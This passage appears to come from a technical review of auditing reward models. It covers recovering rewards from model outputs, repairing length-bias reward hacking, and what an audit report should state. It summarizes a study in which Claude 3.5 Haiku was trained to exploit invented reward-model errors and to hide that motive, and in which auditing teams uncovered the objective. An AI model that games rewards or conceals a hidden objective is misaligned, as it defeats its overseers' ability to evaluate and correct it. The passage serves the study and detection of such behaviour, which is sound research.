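All four repairs beat the length penalty on every measure, and refusals of harmless requests fell without any loss of safety. Beigi and colleagues rank method D last throughout, although it has the best win rate at equal length. The measures cover only the faults that Beigi and colleagues set out to fix, so they can't rule out the kind of bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues found.

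#### Would another reward give the same diagnosis?

Beigi and colleagues prove that the recovered reward is unique up to a constant for each prompt, but only if it predicts correctly for every possible set of responses, which a finite sample can't guarantee.

Suppose every expert answer in the sample is long and helpful, and every baseline answer is short and unhelpful. Rewards that give 2 points for helpfulness and 0 for length, 1 for each, or 0 and 2, all fit equally well. The hacked examples are long and unhelpful, and long answers are rare enough in ordinary texts for IR³ to flag length whenever its weight is positive. Method B, with the penalty at full strength, then produces these repaired scores:

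| Answer | From (2, 0) | From (1, 1) | From (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and helpful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Short and helpful | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Long and unhelpful | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Short and unhelpful | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward needs no repair. After repair, the second reward scores a long, helpful answer no higher than a short, useless one, and the third scores the long, helpful answer lower. The second and third rewards have the same diagnosis, "length is a hacking feature", but the repaired policies would differ.

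The rise in ground-truth reward suggests that the rewards Beigi and colleagues repaired were not this flawed. But an auditor of somebody else's model has no ground truth to check. Beigi and colleagues ran the recovery with three random seeds and three different language models. They report how well the results matched the ground truth, but not whether the runs flagged the same features. Two autoencoders rarely contain identical features, so a sensible comparison would use the total amount that the flagged features contribute to the reward on the same texts, after subtracting each prompt's average. If these totals differ between refits, the diagnosis applies to one recovered reward and not to the expert.

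### What auditors found without recovering a reward

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) studied a related problem by building a model with a known hidden objective. Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. The model also exploited the five errors it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

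Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three with access to its training data all identified the cause and the list of errors, while the fourth, which had no access, failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, although an ordinary search of the training data for "potentially concerning behaviors" would have found the same documents.

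Reward recovery would have had trouble with this model. Pairs of outputs from before and after training might reveal its preference for chocolate, along with dozens of other unrelated preferences. But the model also exploited errors that the researchers described to it only at test time. A reward fitted to earlier outputs couldn't predict this, because all of these behaviors came from what the model believed about reward models.

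Outsiders seldom get training data, so it helps that recovering a reward doesn't require any. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that real training data may not include a small set of documents that explains everything. Even so, an auditor who can get the training data or the original reward model should inspect it before relying on a reward inferred from outputs.

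### What an audit report should state

The law gives auditors little guidance on reward models. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained them, including what the model is designed to optimise for, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them adversarially. The documentation duty covers a reward model used in training, but the Act does not require a separate test of it. These duties do not appear to cover a reward that an outsider recovers only to inspect a model.

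A useful report would state the limits of its findings. The right-hand column of this table gives those limits for the 70M detoxification reward of Joselowitz and colleagues.

| Item | What to state | Detoxification example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Which models wrote the texts, the prompts, the number of pairs and their length | 750 toxic and 750 harmless comments for fitting; unclear how far the expert's own outputs entered |
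| Candidate rewards considered | Which refits the auditor made, how they chose among them, and where the refits disagree | 60 epochs, compared by F1 score; accuracy between repeated runs varied from below 30% to above 80% |
| Range of texts tested | Sources, edited attributes, dialects and groups, with errors for each | 500 held-out comments and 18 original or edited texts |
| Optimisation covered | Method, starting model, β, number of steps and KL divergence reached | PPO on one baseline, with 600 steps and an initial β of 0.035 for the original expert |
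| Conditions for a new audit | Changes that take the reward outside the tested range | A different starting model, longer outputs, a lower β or more steps |

The conditions that trigger a new audit should include some that a developer can measure during training. Two obvious ones are a KL divergence beyond the tested range and an output that scores higher, relative to its prompt's average, than any text in the audit. In the rare-completion example, the second condition would be met the first time the model produced the completion, while it still made up a tiny share of the output.
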